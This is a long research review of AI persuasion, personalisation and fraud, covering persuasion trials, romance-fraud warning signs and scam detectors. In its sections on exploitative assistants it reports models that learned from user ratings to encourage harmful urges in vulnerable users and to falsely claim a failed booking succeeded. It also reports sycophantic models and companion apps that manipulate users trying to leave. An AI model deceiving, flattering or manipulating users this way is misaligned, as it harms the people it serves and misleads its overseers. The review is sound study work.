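Suppose a charity randomly divides 3,000 people into three groups of 1,000. Ten people donate in the group that receives no appeal, 50 in the group that receives a standard appeal, and 55 in the group whose appeals an AI model has matched to their values. The standard appeal raises the donation rate by 4 percentage points and the matched appeal raises it by 4.5, so matching adds half a point. Matching accounts for only 5 of the 45 extra donors, though the charity could truthfully say that matched appeals brought in more than five times as many donors as no appeal. Even those 5 could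 be luck, since chance can easily produce a gap of 10 donors between groups of this size.

### Debates with and without personal data

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people took part in short debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant debated either another person or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

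When GPT-4 had the six facts, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when they debated a person who lacked the facts. This comparison changes both the opponent and the information, so it doesn't isolate the gain from personal data. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts gives a smaller estimate of 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The article originally reported this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the *Author Correction* (2026) changed the p-value to 0.07 and withdrew the claim of significance.

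If 30% of people ended up agreeing with GPT-4 when it had no personal facts about them, the best estimate with those facts would be about 39%, but anything from 29% to 49% would fit the data. GPT-4's arguments were similar in both conditions on measures such as tone and analytical language, so it isn't clear how it used the facts. None of the six facts is a value, although political affiliation is a clue to some.

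In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 AI models that tried to persuade them of an assigned position on a political issue. The researchers tried three ways of using personal information. They gave some models the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it. They trained others on such data plus nine demographic and political facts about each person. In the third method, a separate model trained on the same data chose the reply most likely to persuade that participant.

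On average, personal information added 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and none of the methods added more than 1 point. Other changes had larger effects:

| Change | Extra persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Using personal information | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Instructing the model to give facts and evidence | 2.29 |
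| Having a second model pick the most persuasive reply (open-source models) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of sending one message | 2.94 to 3.60 |

This study is more relevant to fraud than the debates because participants wrote down reasons for their political opinions, and such reasons often show what is important to a person. The researchers also tested moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the other person's moral values. Models told to use it persuaded people less than models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, so appeals to values may have done worse because they left less room for facts.

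Two other experiments also found little or no gain from personalisation. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that tailored political messages were much more persuasive than a single generic one. In the Zurich Reddit experiment, personalised replies did only slightly better than generic ones.

A model without a profile can still adjust to what the other person writes during a conversation. Comparing models with and without a profile therefore measures only what the profile adds to the information people reveal as they talk. The gain may be small because people reveal so much. Workers in the scam compounds rely on people's openness when they collect a target's "key information" in the first few chats.

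### Messages matched to values and personality

Few trials have tested whether a profile of someone's values or personality makes persuasion stronger. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used personalisation of any kind. Early results were mixed. In a working paper, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) describe one experiment in which messages that ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than generic ones, and another in which matching political advertisements to readers' personalities made them only slightly more persuasive.

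In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) compared messages matched to the reader with generic ones. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 participants, people read six social media posts appealing for cancer charities and divided a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Human writers or GPT-4.5 wrote the posts. Some posts matched the reader's age group, gender, political leaning and religiosity, some were generic, and others suited a reader with the opposite characteristics.

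In the first experiment, matched posts raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, they received an average of 13.7% of the 10-cent bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts, so using the profile added about a quarter of a cent per post. This may overstate the gain because all six posts drew on the same bonus, so a matched post could take money from another charity without making the reader more generous.

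A wrong profile hurt the AI-written posts more than a correct one helped them. In the second experiment, readers rated the persuasiveness of matched AI posts at 4.93 out of 7, generic ones at 4.94 and mismatched ones at 4.55. The mismatched profiles were wrong about nearly everything, which real profiles would seldom be. But the profiles that Yun and colleagues' system inferred from a month of chat contained many errors, and an agent that relied on such a profile could lose some of what it gained from tailoring its messages.

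### How well AI persuades without a profile

An agent could still do harm even if knowing a person's values made it only slightly more persuasive, because AI can be very persuasive without a profile. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The models moved people's opinions on UK policy 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The models also moved opinions 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

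In the last of the four experiments, participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject. The researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation achieves in practice, not to match its appeal to the donor's values.

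The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters. When limited to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who said they relied on facts.

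The total number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested deception more directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, instructing AI models to argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, and people who heard the case for a conspiracy trusted AI more afterwards than those who heard the case against. Nothing in these results suggests that a seller of fake investments would be much hindered by having to make false claims.

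### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these studies, participants were asked to discuss a particular subject. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a situation closer to ordinary use. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

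Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracies, because a chatbot cannot make users sit through a political argument.

The comparison does not establish that secrecy weakened the covert arguments, because the two conditions also differed in how much argument people encountered. The covert chatbot had to wait for the user to mention the policy, while the open conversation was entirely about it. Participants in the open condition had also probably heard the arguments more recently when they gave their final opinions. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, telling people in advance that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken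 the effect, but removing facts and counterarguments weakened it sharply.

Romance-baiting combines features of the covert chatbot and open conversation conditions. The fraudster openly recommends investing, without waiting for the subject to arise, but hides who is speaking and why. Neither condition included an open request with a hidden motive.

### From political opinions to fraud

The small gain from a profile in the opinion trials may be a poor guide to its effect on payments. People lose nothing by reporting a changed opinion in a survey, but a fraud victim has to send money. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues asked AI models to persuade people to sign real petitions. The models succeeded, but their effects on opinions and on actions were not correlated, and conversations packed with information were less effective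 at producing action.

Persuasion could be weaker or stronger in real fraud than in the experiments. People presumably defend their savings more carefully than an opinion about school uniforms, and even the real donations came out of a £1 bonus that participants had only just received. But a fraudster has weeks to prepare the request. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) argues that a request can become more persuasive once trust has developed, and that testing single replies would miss this. Victims of romance fraud also believe the request comes from a partner, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues note that the persuaders in their 2026 experiments were all strangers to the participants.

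How long an effect lasts also matters less in fraud than in politics. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they could no longer detect an effect on giving. A political campaign needs a change of mind to last until election day, but a fraudster needs it to last only until the victim sends the money. Fiona, one of the victims Whitty interviewed, lost more than £90,000 over a weekend.

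A small average effect can also hide a large effect on the few people who matter most to a fraudster. Suppose a profile makes no difference to 98 people in 100 but raises the chance of payment by 50 percentage points for the other two. The average gain in a trial would be 1 point, which might reasonably be called small, but a fraudster who could identify those two people would be interested only in them.

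Even a small gain per target can be profitable if each conversation costs little. The compound where Koorimannil worked had records of about 50,000 targets in one month. An increase of half a percentage point, as in the charity example, would mean 250 more victims. This is only an illustration, since no one has measured how much a profile increases the success of a real fraud.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's success at persuading people in experiments has not carried over to the real world. This is a useful caution about elections, but fraudsters and dating-app operators already use AI to influence people for money. No one yet knows how many of their victims would have paid without the AI.

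### Four ways to use a profile

The trials mostly test whether a profile helps a model choose its argument. A fraudster or a company could also use a profile to choose whom to target and when, or to appear to understand the person.

A profile can help with targeting even if it doesn't change a word of the message. Suppose a team has time to pursue 100 people out of 1,000, of whom 20 would eventually pay. If it chose at random, it would find about two of the 20. If profiles pointed it to a group in which one person in ten would pay, it would find about ten with the same script. A randomised trial excludes this gain because the researchers decide who receives which message. But selection is central to how the compounds work. Doreen Pike's paid-off house and quick replies, for example, made her worth pursuing before anyone had thought about how to persuade her.

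Fraudsters can also change what they offer, whereas the models in the trials had to argue for a fixed position and could change only their arguments. A fraudster can invent whatever the target wants, such as the shared life in France offered to Fiona. For Doreen, it might be an investment that would cover her grandson's college costs and leave her son with nothing to worry about. Trials that keep the offer the same probably underestimate how much a profile helps someone who can make up the offer.

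Timing is the least studied use of what a model knows about a person. Doreen's assistant has stored that she finds Sunday afternoons lonely, and a suggestion to pay for a companionship service might work better at that time than on a busy Tuesday. None of the trials varied timing based on such knowledge. The covert chatbot in Velez and colleagues' experiment waited for a subject to come up, not for the user to be tired, lonely or short of money. Researchers could test timing by sending everyone the same harmless offer and randomizing whether it arrives when their profile suggests they would be receptive. A long record should help more with timing than with choosing an argument, because a single conversation seldom reveals someone's weekly routine.

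An agent may also use a profile to appear to understand someone, without necessarily making any single message more persuasive. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) summarises experiments in which changing an agent's emotional language or apparent personality altered how much people trusted it and how empathetic they found it, but did not consistently change how much they gave to charity. This is evidence against a simple link between feeling understood and giving money. But the experiments measured donations after a conversation about giving. In romance fraud, feeling understood first keeps the target talking, sometimes for months, before the fraudster asks for anything.

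It is also uncertain how much an agent needs to know to give this impression. Participants in the donation experiment rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, although it had focused on facts about the charity. Yun and colleagues' profiles also convinced most participants, despite being only moderately accurate. General warmth and a few remembered details may be enough. To test this, researchers would have to give the same agent a correct profile, a wrong one or none, let people talk to it for several weeks, and record who was still replying and who then agreed to a harmless request.

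## How an assistant could exploit its users without a fraudster behind it

In the persuasion trials, researchers told the AI models what to argue for. A company could likewise tell its assistant to favour a product. But an assistant could also learn to exploit its users without anyone telling it to, because developers train assistants to give replies that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of replies that harm them.

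### How training can reward exploitation

Suppose a developer trains an assistant on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training pushes the assistant towards the replies each user is most likely to approve of, because the ratings don't directly record how much good a reply does that user. This usually does little harm, since people tend to like replies that help them, but it endangers users who approve of something that is bad for them.

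Imagine that 2% of users are susceptible to flattery in this way. A candid reply wins approval from 60% of all users, while a flattering one wins it from 90% of susceptible users and 30% of the rest. If the assistant must treat everyone alike, flattery earns an average of 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.30 = 31.2%, so candour wins easily. If it can tell the two groups apart, it scores highest by flattering the susceptible users and being candid with everyone else:

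0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.60 = 60.6%

The average rises by only 0.6 percentage points, or six extra approvals in 1,000 conversations. A developer watching the average would hardly notice, but all 20 susceptible users in that thousand would be getting worse advice.

The assistant doesn't have to be certain who is susceptible. If a user has probability q of being susceptible, flattery earns 0.90q + 0.30(1 − q), which is more than 60% once q passes one half. Since only one user in 50 is susceptible, a single clue would have to be more than 49 times as common among susceptible users as among others to raise q that far. Few remarks in a chat are that revealing, but three independent clues, each four times as common among susceptible users, would be enough (4 × 4 × 4 = 64). An assistant with months of stored memories has many chances to find three. A profile could therefore help an assistant decide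 whom to flatter even if it hardly improves any single argument.

The formula is too simple because it holds approval fixed. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argue that people's preferences change through their interactions with an AI system. Someone who gets used to agreement may begin to rate candid replies lower, and those lower ratings would then look like the user's own taste, even though the assistant had caused them.

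Developers can already predict what an individual user will approve of. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a model that takes a person's last 150 interactions on a Chinese-language content platform and predicts whether that person will like, share or dislike the next item. The work concerns posts, not an assistant's replies, and the same kind of prediction helps services find things people really want.

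### Models that learned whom to target

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) showed this kind of targeting with simulated users. The researchers repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to be safe, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other AI models playing the users.

In one setting, users described a harmful urge, such as to use drugs, to a chatbot acting as a therapist. Some users were "gameable", meaning they would approve if the chatbot encouraged the urge. Their descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. The result held when the descriptions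 no longer said that the gameable users were gullible.

In another setting, users did not have to be especially vulnerable to be deceived. The chatbot tried to book a ticket, the booking tool failed, and the user could not see the error. Because users disliked hearing about errors, the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the chatbot began talking users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

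Adding safety examples also did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. It improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, however, which could have given a developer false confidence. When only 2% of users were gameable, the model's scores for sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training. In the reasoning it wrote before replying, the model usually presented the harmful advice as good for the user.

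Scam compounds also treat people differently, but they drop those who seem unlikely to pay. The trained model kept serving its other users well. In a real service, those users could honestly recommend the assistant to friends, much as early investors in a Ponzi scheme can honestly say they were paid.

The experiment shows how training on exploitable feedback can affect a model, but not how many real people give such feedback, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and training over as many as ten was unstable. The models are old, although the harmful behaviour also appeared in a larger one with 27 billion parameters. As expected in the training case, the models flattered and deceived users but had no reason to ask for money.

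### What real users approve of

Later studies have examined real people's approval, though without retraining a model to exploit it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and outside researchers, analysed more than 500,000 conversations with Claude that users had rated. It used an AI model to look for "disempowerment potential", the possibility that a conversation would lead someone to form false beliefs, hand moral judgements over to the AI, or act against their own values.

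Users gave a higher share of thumbs-up ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms than to conversations in general. Approval was also above average when users seemed to have actually adopted a false belief. It was well below average when they had made judgements or taken actions that did not reflect their values, probably because many of them said they regretted it. Users therefore seem to have marked conversations down for harms they noticed, but not for false beliefs they still held.

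The ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated more candid replies. Developers also rarely train on raw ratings alone. They often use a preference model, which learns from people's choices to predict which of two replies is better. Sharma and colleagues tested a standard one on 360 invented conversations designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering replies were. The preference model was therefore safer than raw ratings, but it did little to discourage such replies.

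The causal evidence on sycophancy is stronger. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model became about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. The paper's title says that sycophancy promotes dependence, but the experiment measured only a stated intention to use the model again after one conversation,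 which is much weaker than dependence.

The paper's preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), also reports that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. A romance fraudster isolates a victim by asking for secrecy. An assistant could isolate a user more mildly by leaving out what a daughter or friend might think.

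### When memory encourages agreement

An assistant with memory can agree with a view that the user hasn't mentioned in the current conversation. Doreen Pike's assistant has a stored note that she wants to stay in her own home. If she asks how common serious falls are among people over 65 who live alone, the correct answer doesn't depend on that wish. An assistant that plays down the risk to suit her wish is showing memory-induced sycophancy.

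*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for this problem. It gave each model a list of stored facts about an invented user, followed by a question that called for a neutral answer. The median failure rate was 97% on these tests and 53% on a separate set, where models failed by bringing memories from one part of the user's life into an unrelated question.

The researchers used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and kept the ones that also worked on models outside the search. The failure rates therefore don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. The problem is easy to provoke in nearly all the models, but an ordinary user might seldom meet it. Only four of the 200 sycophancy tests concerned money, so they provide little evidence about financial advice.

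Stored memories can also make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found this effect with harmless personal memories, apparently because the memories made the requests seem innocent.

### How often real conversations show signs of harm

To estimate everyday rates, Sharma and colleagues also examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and fewer had severe potential to distort value judgements or actions. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute crisis.

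About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which accounted for about 40% of all use. Signs of actual harm were much less common. About one conversation in 2,100 showed a user adopting a false belief, and about one in 5,600 showed someone taking an action that did not reflect their values. Some users sent a partner or relative a message written by Claude and immediately regretted it.

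If its rate were equally low, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Other services may have quite different rates because their models and users differ.

The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because Sharma and colleagues could see only one conversation at a time, and a user who regrets a decision a month later may never mention it to the assistant. The figures for potential harm include people who may have been happy with the help they received. Among the rated conversations, the share with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but they could not tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people giving ratings had changed.

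None of this shows that Claude was exploiting people. In the most common pattern, users asked for agreement or instructions and Claude gave them what they asked for. But the lonely and distressed people fraudsters have to search for were already talking to Claude, often about the decisions on which they were easiest to influence.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

The business interest is easier to see in companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what these apps do when a user tries to leave. Five of the six apps in the audit sold premium features, and three showed advertisements, so most could earn more by keeping people talking.

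GPT-4o played the user on six companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Five of the apps responded with emotional manipulation to 374 of 1,000 farewells (37.4%), with rates ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59.0% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, did so in none of its 200 conversations. The paper's abstract gives 37% as the share of all 1,200 farewells, but that figure leaves out Flourish, and the share with it included is 31%.

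The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the companion would suffer if the user left, pressed the user to answer a question, or hinted at something the user would miss. Some described the companion grabbing the user's arm.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of these tactics on 1,161 people who had each chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and said how they would react to an app that used it.

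| Reply to a goodbye | Average stay afterwards (seconds) | Intention to quit the app (0–100) | Intention to speak badly of it (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | 16 | 46 | 35 |
| **Hint at something the user will miss** | 98 | 43 | 36 |
| **Refusal to let the user go** | 63 | 74 | 67 |
| **Pressure to answer** | 55 | 60 | 52 |
| **"You're leaving already?"** | 43 | 48 | 39 |
| **Claim that the companion needs the user** | 42 | 70 | 62 |

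All five tactics kept people talking longer than a neutral goodbye did. In the most effective one, the companion said it wanted to say one more thing. People stayed out of curiosity, but they didn't enjoy the conversation more. With the other tactics, people often wrote back in anger or out of politeness. In about three-quarters of 250 conversations that continued after the goodbye, the person said again that they wanted to leave.

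The effect did not depend on a long relationship. In another experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. Users are more likely to say goodbye after a long conversation, so the tactic would reach an app's most engaged users most often.

An extra 82 seconds is a small harm, and the participants were paid to be there. The cause of the replies is also unclear. A company may have written instructions to keep users talking, but some of the apps offer characters created by users, and a model may have learned clingy farewells from fiction. The result for Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave, whatever caused the replies in the other apps.

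### Engagement, commissions and spending

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how Meta trained the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger to be more engaging. In seven-day trials with real users, seven of the eight newly released models raised engagement, with gains of up to 19.4% on a measure of engagement depth.

The main training signal came from paid annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. The team also built models to predict users' reactions, and used two of them to help choose training examples. One predicted a thumbs-up, and the other whether the user would send another message within ten minutes.

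Higher engagement is not evidence of exploitation, because the team also trained the models to follow instructions better and to avoid needless refusals and stock phrases, which makes a chatbot more pleasant to use. But a prediction of whether someone will write again cannot distinguish a person who is enjoying the conversation from one who has said goodbye and wants to know what the chatbot's "one more thing" is. In the farewell experiment, that hint raised the average number of further messages from 0.23 to 3.60. A seven-day trial would also miss regret that took a month to develop.

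Advertising in an assistant creates a more direct conflict of interest, because the company can earn money from a particular answer. Suppose Doreen asks how to make her house safer. A free safety check from a local charity and a monthly alarm contract would both sound reasonable to her, with predicted approval of 80% and 79%. If the company scores each option by its predicted approval plus one point for every $10 the company earns, a $40 commission raises the contract's score to 83 and puts it first. Even this small weight on revenue changes the recommendation, because Doreen cannot tell which option is better.

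If the assistant had recommended something plainly absurd, Doreen's disapproval would have outweighed the commission. Commercial steering should therefore be most common where people depend most on advice, such as when they buy insurance, annuities and medical products. In these cases, a profile helps the company predict what the customer will find plausible. Doreen wants to stay in her own home, so an alarm is easy to justify to her whether or not she needs one.

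A romance fraudster has to persuade the victim to make each payment, but an assistant that can spend its user's money does not. If Doreen has authorised her assistant to make purchases under $50, it can choose the supplier, the delivery option and the renewal terms itself. She would receive real goods, so she would lose only the difference between what she paid and what a loyal agent would have paid. An extra $3 a month from each of a million customers comes to $36 million a year, which equals the losses of about 900 romance fraud victims at the average in the FBI's complaints.

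Researchers could detect steering by giving an assistant two equally good products and randomly changing which one pays a commission. If its recommendation follows the commission, the commission is influencing it. They would still need to test whether customers buy what it recommends. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) makes this distinction for decisions about public policy, finance and health by measuring how often a model tries to manipulate people separately from whether it succeeds. A model that often tries but fails needs a different response from one that rarely tries but usually succeeds.

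### Reputation, liability and repeat custom

A company can reply that, unlike a fraudster, it has a reputation to protect, customers it wants to keep, assets that a court can reach, and records of what its assistant said. A fraudster can disappear after taking $40,000, but a company that took the same amount would face a lawsuit and bad publicity.

This is a good argument against expecting established companies to commit open theft or invent false identities on a large scale. It is weaker for companies that can easily change their names or operate from abroad, as the studio behind the AI dating apps did. Its strength also depends on how long the company expects to keep a customer. Suppose Doreen earns the company $10 a month in profit and will probably stay for 20 months, so $200 is at stake. Selling her the alarm contract for a $40 commission pays only if the chance that she finds out and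 leaves is below 20%. If she would probably have left after three months anyway, only $30 is at stake, and the sale pays even if she is certain to find out. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps eventually lose many of their users, which gives the companies that run them less reason to protect the relationship.

Clumsy manipulation also hurts a company's reputation more than effective manipulation does. In the farewell experiments, people said they would abandon and criticise an app whose companion refused to let them go. The hint that kept people longest had no significant effect on either intention, or on whether people thought the company deserved to be sued. Participants were reacting to an imaginary app, but a company that tested its own replies this way would learn to drop the refusals and keep the hint.

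User satisfaction is a poor safeguard because people in the studies of sycophancy and disempowerment often preferred the replies that served them worse. Users are also unlikely to notice if an assistant slightly favours expensive products.

Liability works best when someone has suffered a large loss and can trace it to a particular statement. Doreen could probably show that a fake trading site took her savings. She would find it much harder to prove that her assistant made her spend an extra $36 in a year, and it would hardly be worth trying.

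The company's most convincing advantage is its logs, since fraud investigators often have only the messages that the victim kept. Sharma and colleagues showed that a company can search more than a million conversations for signs of harm, using AI to summarise them so that staff don't have to read them. But a series of replies can be harmful even if each one is acceptable by itself. Li and colleagues give the example of someone who repeatedly asks whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Every answer may be kind and plausible, yet together they may make it harder for the person to consider another explanation. Logs also don't show what the person did afterwards, including whom they stopped calling.

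Finding targeted behaviour would require comparing how the assistant answers the same question for users with different profiles. The company is in the best position to do this, but a bad result would embarrass it. Williams and colleagues point out that harmful behaviour may appear only with the kinds of users whose conversations the model was trained on, and outsiders usually don't have those conversations to use in tests.

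The reply assumes that someone is weighing the profit against the risk. Nobody makes that comparison in the training case, and thumbs-up ratings don't reflect the risk of a lawsuit years later. Concern for reputation can help only if someone at the company looks for the problem and is willing to accept lower approval or engagement to fix it.

Even repeat use can be a misleading sign of how well an assistant serves its users. An assistant that has learned about Doreen's family, pension and house over eight months is inconvenient to replace. She may stay with it even if a rival would serve her better, and the company would count her as a loyal customer.

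## Which warning signs recur, and which would show in an assistant

Users can approve of an exploitative assistant and keep using it, so their approval and continued use give little warning of exploitation. Victims, regulators and researchers have described other warning signs, most of which are ways people behave when feigning love or friendship. A well-designed assistant shows several of these signs every day.

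### Nine signs and where they appear

| Sign | In romance fraud | In affinity fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Fast intimacy | First weeks: declarations of love, talk of marriage | Seldom needed, because members already trust one another |
| Striking similarity | Profile and grooming: the persona changes to suit the target | From the start, and often real |
| Move to a private channel | Soon after first contact | Not needed: a promoter can address a whole congregation |
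| Secrecy | Grooming: the target should not tell family or friends | With the offer: the details are "confidential" |
| Separation from friends and advisers | Grooming, and again when the target hesitates | Applies to outsiders, while members recommend the investment to each other |
| Identity that nobody can check | Throughout: no meetings, excuses about calls | The promoter is often who he says he is, but the investment is hard to check |
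| Urgency | With the request: an invented crisis | With the offer: a "once-in-a-lifetime" chance |
| Request for money | Usually after weeks or months | Often in the first pitch |
| Hurt or blame when doubted | After a question or a refusal | When a member declines and seems disloyal |

Romance fraud and affinity fraud share fewer warning signs than general advice about scams suggests. Watching for sudden declarations of love, or for a man who would not show his face, would not have alerted churchgoers to Ephren Taylor. The SEC's bulletin on affinity fraud focuses on the offer, and its warning signs include guaranteed returns, "inside" information and promoters who have no time to put the details in writing. A written document is little proof that an offer is legitimate, though, since three of the seven schemes in the bulletin sold promissory notes.

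The most consistent warning sign of romance fraud may be an attempt to move the conversation to a private channel. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan found that fraudsters who meet a target on a dating site or social network almost always try this. Later, when the target questions something, the fraudster acts hurt and blames them, which is part of a pattern of behaviour that some criminologists compare with coercive control.

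### What victims noticed at the time

In *When Suspicion Becomes Detection*, Amirkhani, Krüger and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 people in Iran who had met someone using a false identity while dating online. Some had lost money, but others had suffered sexual exploitation or lost only the relationship, so not every case is romance fraud in the strict sense.

Seven of the 24 mentioned exaggeration, such as boasts of wealth or a marriage proposal after six weeks. Several signs appeared only when the victim tried to check something. One man vanished for 19 days after a woman asked him for a photo. Another told his girlfriend to unfollow all his friends on Instagram, which would have stopped her from learning about him through them.

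Noticing a warning sign often did not change what victims did. A man called Arman stopped acting on his suspicions because his partner threatened to leave whenever he questioned her. Others asked for proof and received forged identity cards or train tickets, which restored their trust for a while. A woman called Bita chatted with a man until four or five in the morning for about a year and never suspected anything, because he gave her so much attention. Friends and relatives often saw the problem first, which helps explain why fraudsters try to keep them away from victims.

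The meaning of a sign also depends on where people live. A woman called Rahil said that in her city a neighbour could beat her for being seen with a man, so a boyfriend who avoided meeting her in public seemed normal. The same behaviour would be stranger in a place where such violence is less likely, such as Ohio.

Professionals can miss the signs too. In *Addressing Cyberscams and Acquired Brain Injury*, a study of clinicians and service providers, one participant recalled a scammer whose experiences matched the client's so well that it was "all just too perfect", but a therapist admitted finding such stories convincing.

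### Common signs and telling signs

A team at Georgia State University reviewed nearly 10,000 reports from websites where victims warn others (Reetz, 2023, *Researchers identify how scammers target victims on dating apps*). The recurring themes included similarity, guilt, invented crises, a quick move away from the app, pressure to decide, and refusal to talk by phone or send recent photographs.

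Reetz lists these themes without saying how often each occurred. Exact counts alone would not show which themes are useful warning signs. A sign is useful only if it is more common in fraud than elsewhere, and the websites contain no reports about honest relationships for comparison.

If daily messages occurred in 95% of romance frauds and 70% of honest new relationships online, they would multiply the odds of fraud by only about 1.4. If a request to mislead the bank occurred in 10% of frauds and 0.1% of honest relationships, it would multiply the odds by 100, making it much stronger evidence even though most frauds would not include it.

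Meeting someone on social media is also weak evidence that they are a fraudster. The FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) states that nearly 60% of people who lost money to romance fraud in 2025 first met the fraudster on social media, but plenty of honest friendships begin there too.

People are also poor at weighing such evidence. *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues* reports three online experiments with 310 participants in all. Participants judged whether others were lying partly by whether they lied themselves, which did not predict others' lying, and gave too little weight to statistical cues that did. An honest person who judges a suitor this way will tend to trust him. A list of warning signs could correct that tendency, but it would work better if someone had measured how common each sign is among honest people.

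### What automatic detectors have picked up

*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes a detector that keeps a running summary of a conversation and looks for inconsistent identities, grooming, secrecy, moves to other channels and requests for money. In a test on 83 real romance-fraud conversations with a median length of 469 messages, it flagged all of them, typically by the sixth message.

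That collection contained no honest conversations, so a program that flagged every stranger would have scored just as well. Few fraudsters ask for secrecy or money within six messages, so the detector was presumably reacting to the opening approach and to personas such as military officers, oil workers and celebrities, which a more careful fraudster could avoid.

A second test included 128 scams of eight types and 150 harmless conversations. The detector caught 126 scams and wrongly flagged four harmless conversations. For 94 of those 126 scams, the decisive evidence came from the conversation as a whole, which is consistent with the failure of moderation filters that read one message at a time. The detector also caught all 18 scams that ChatGPT had written.

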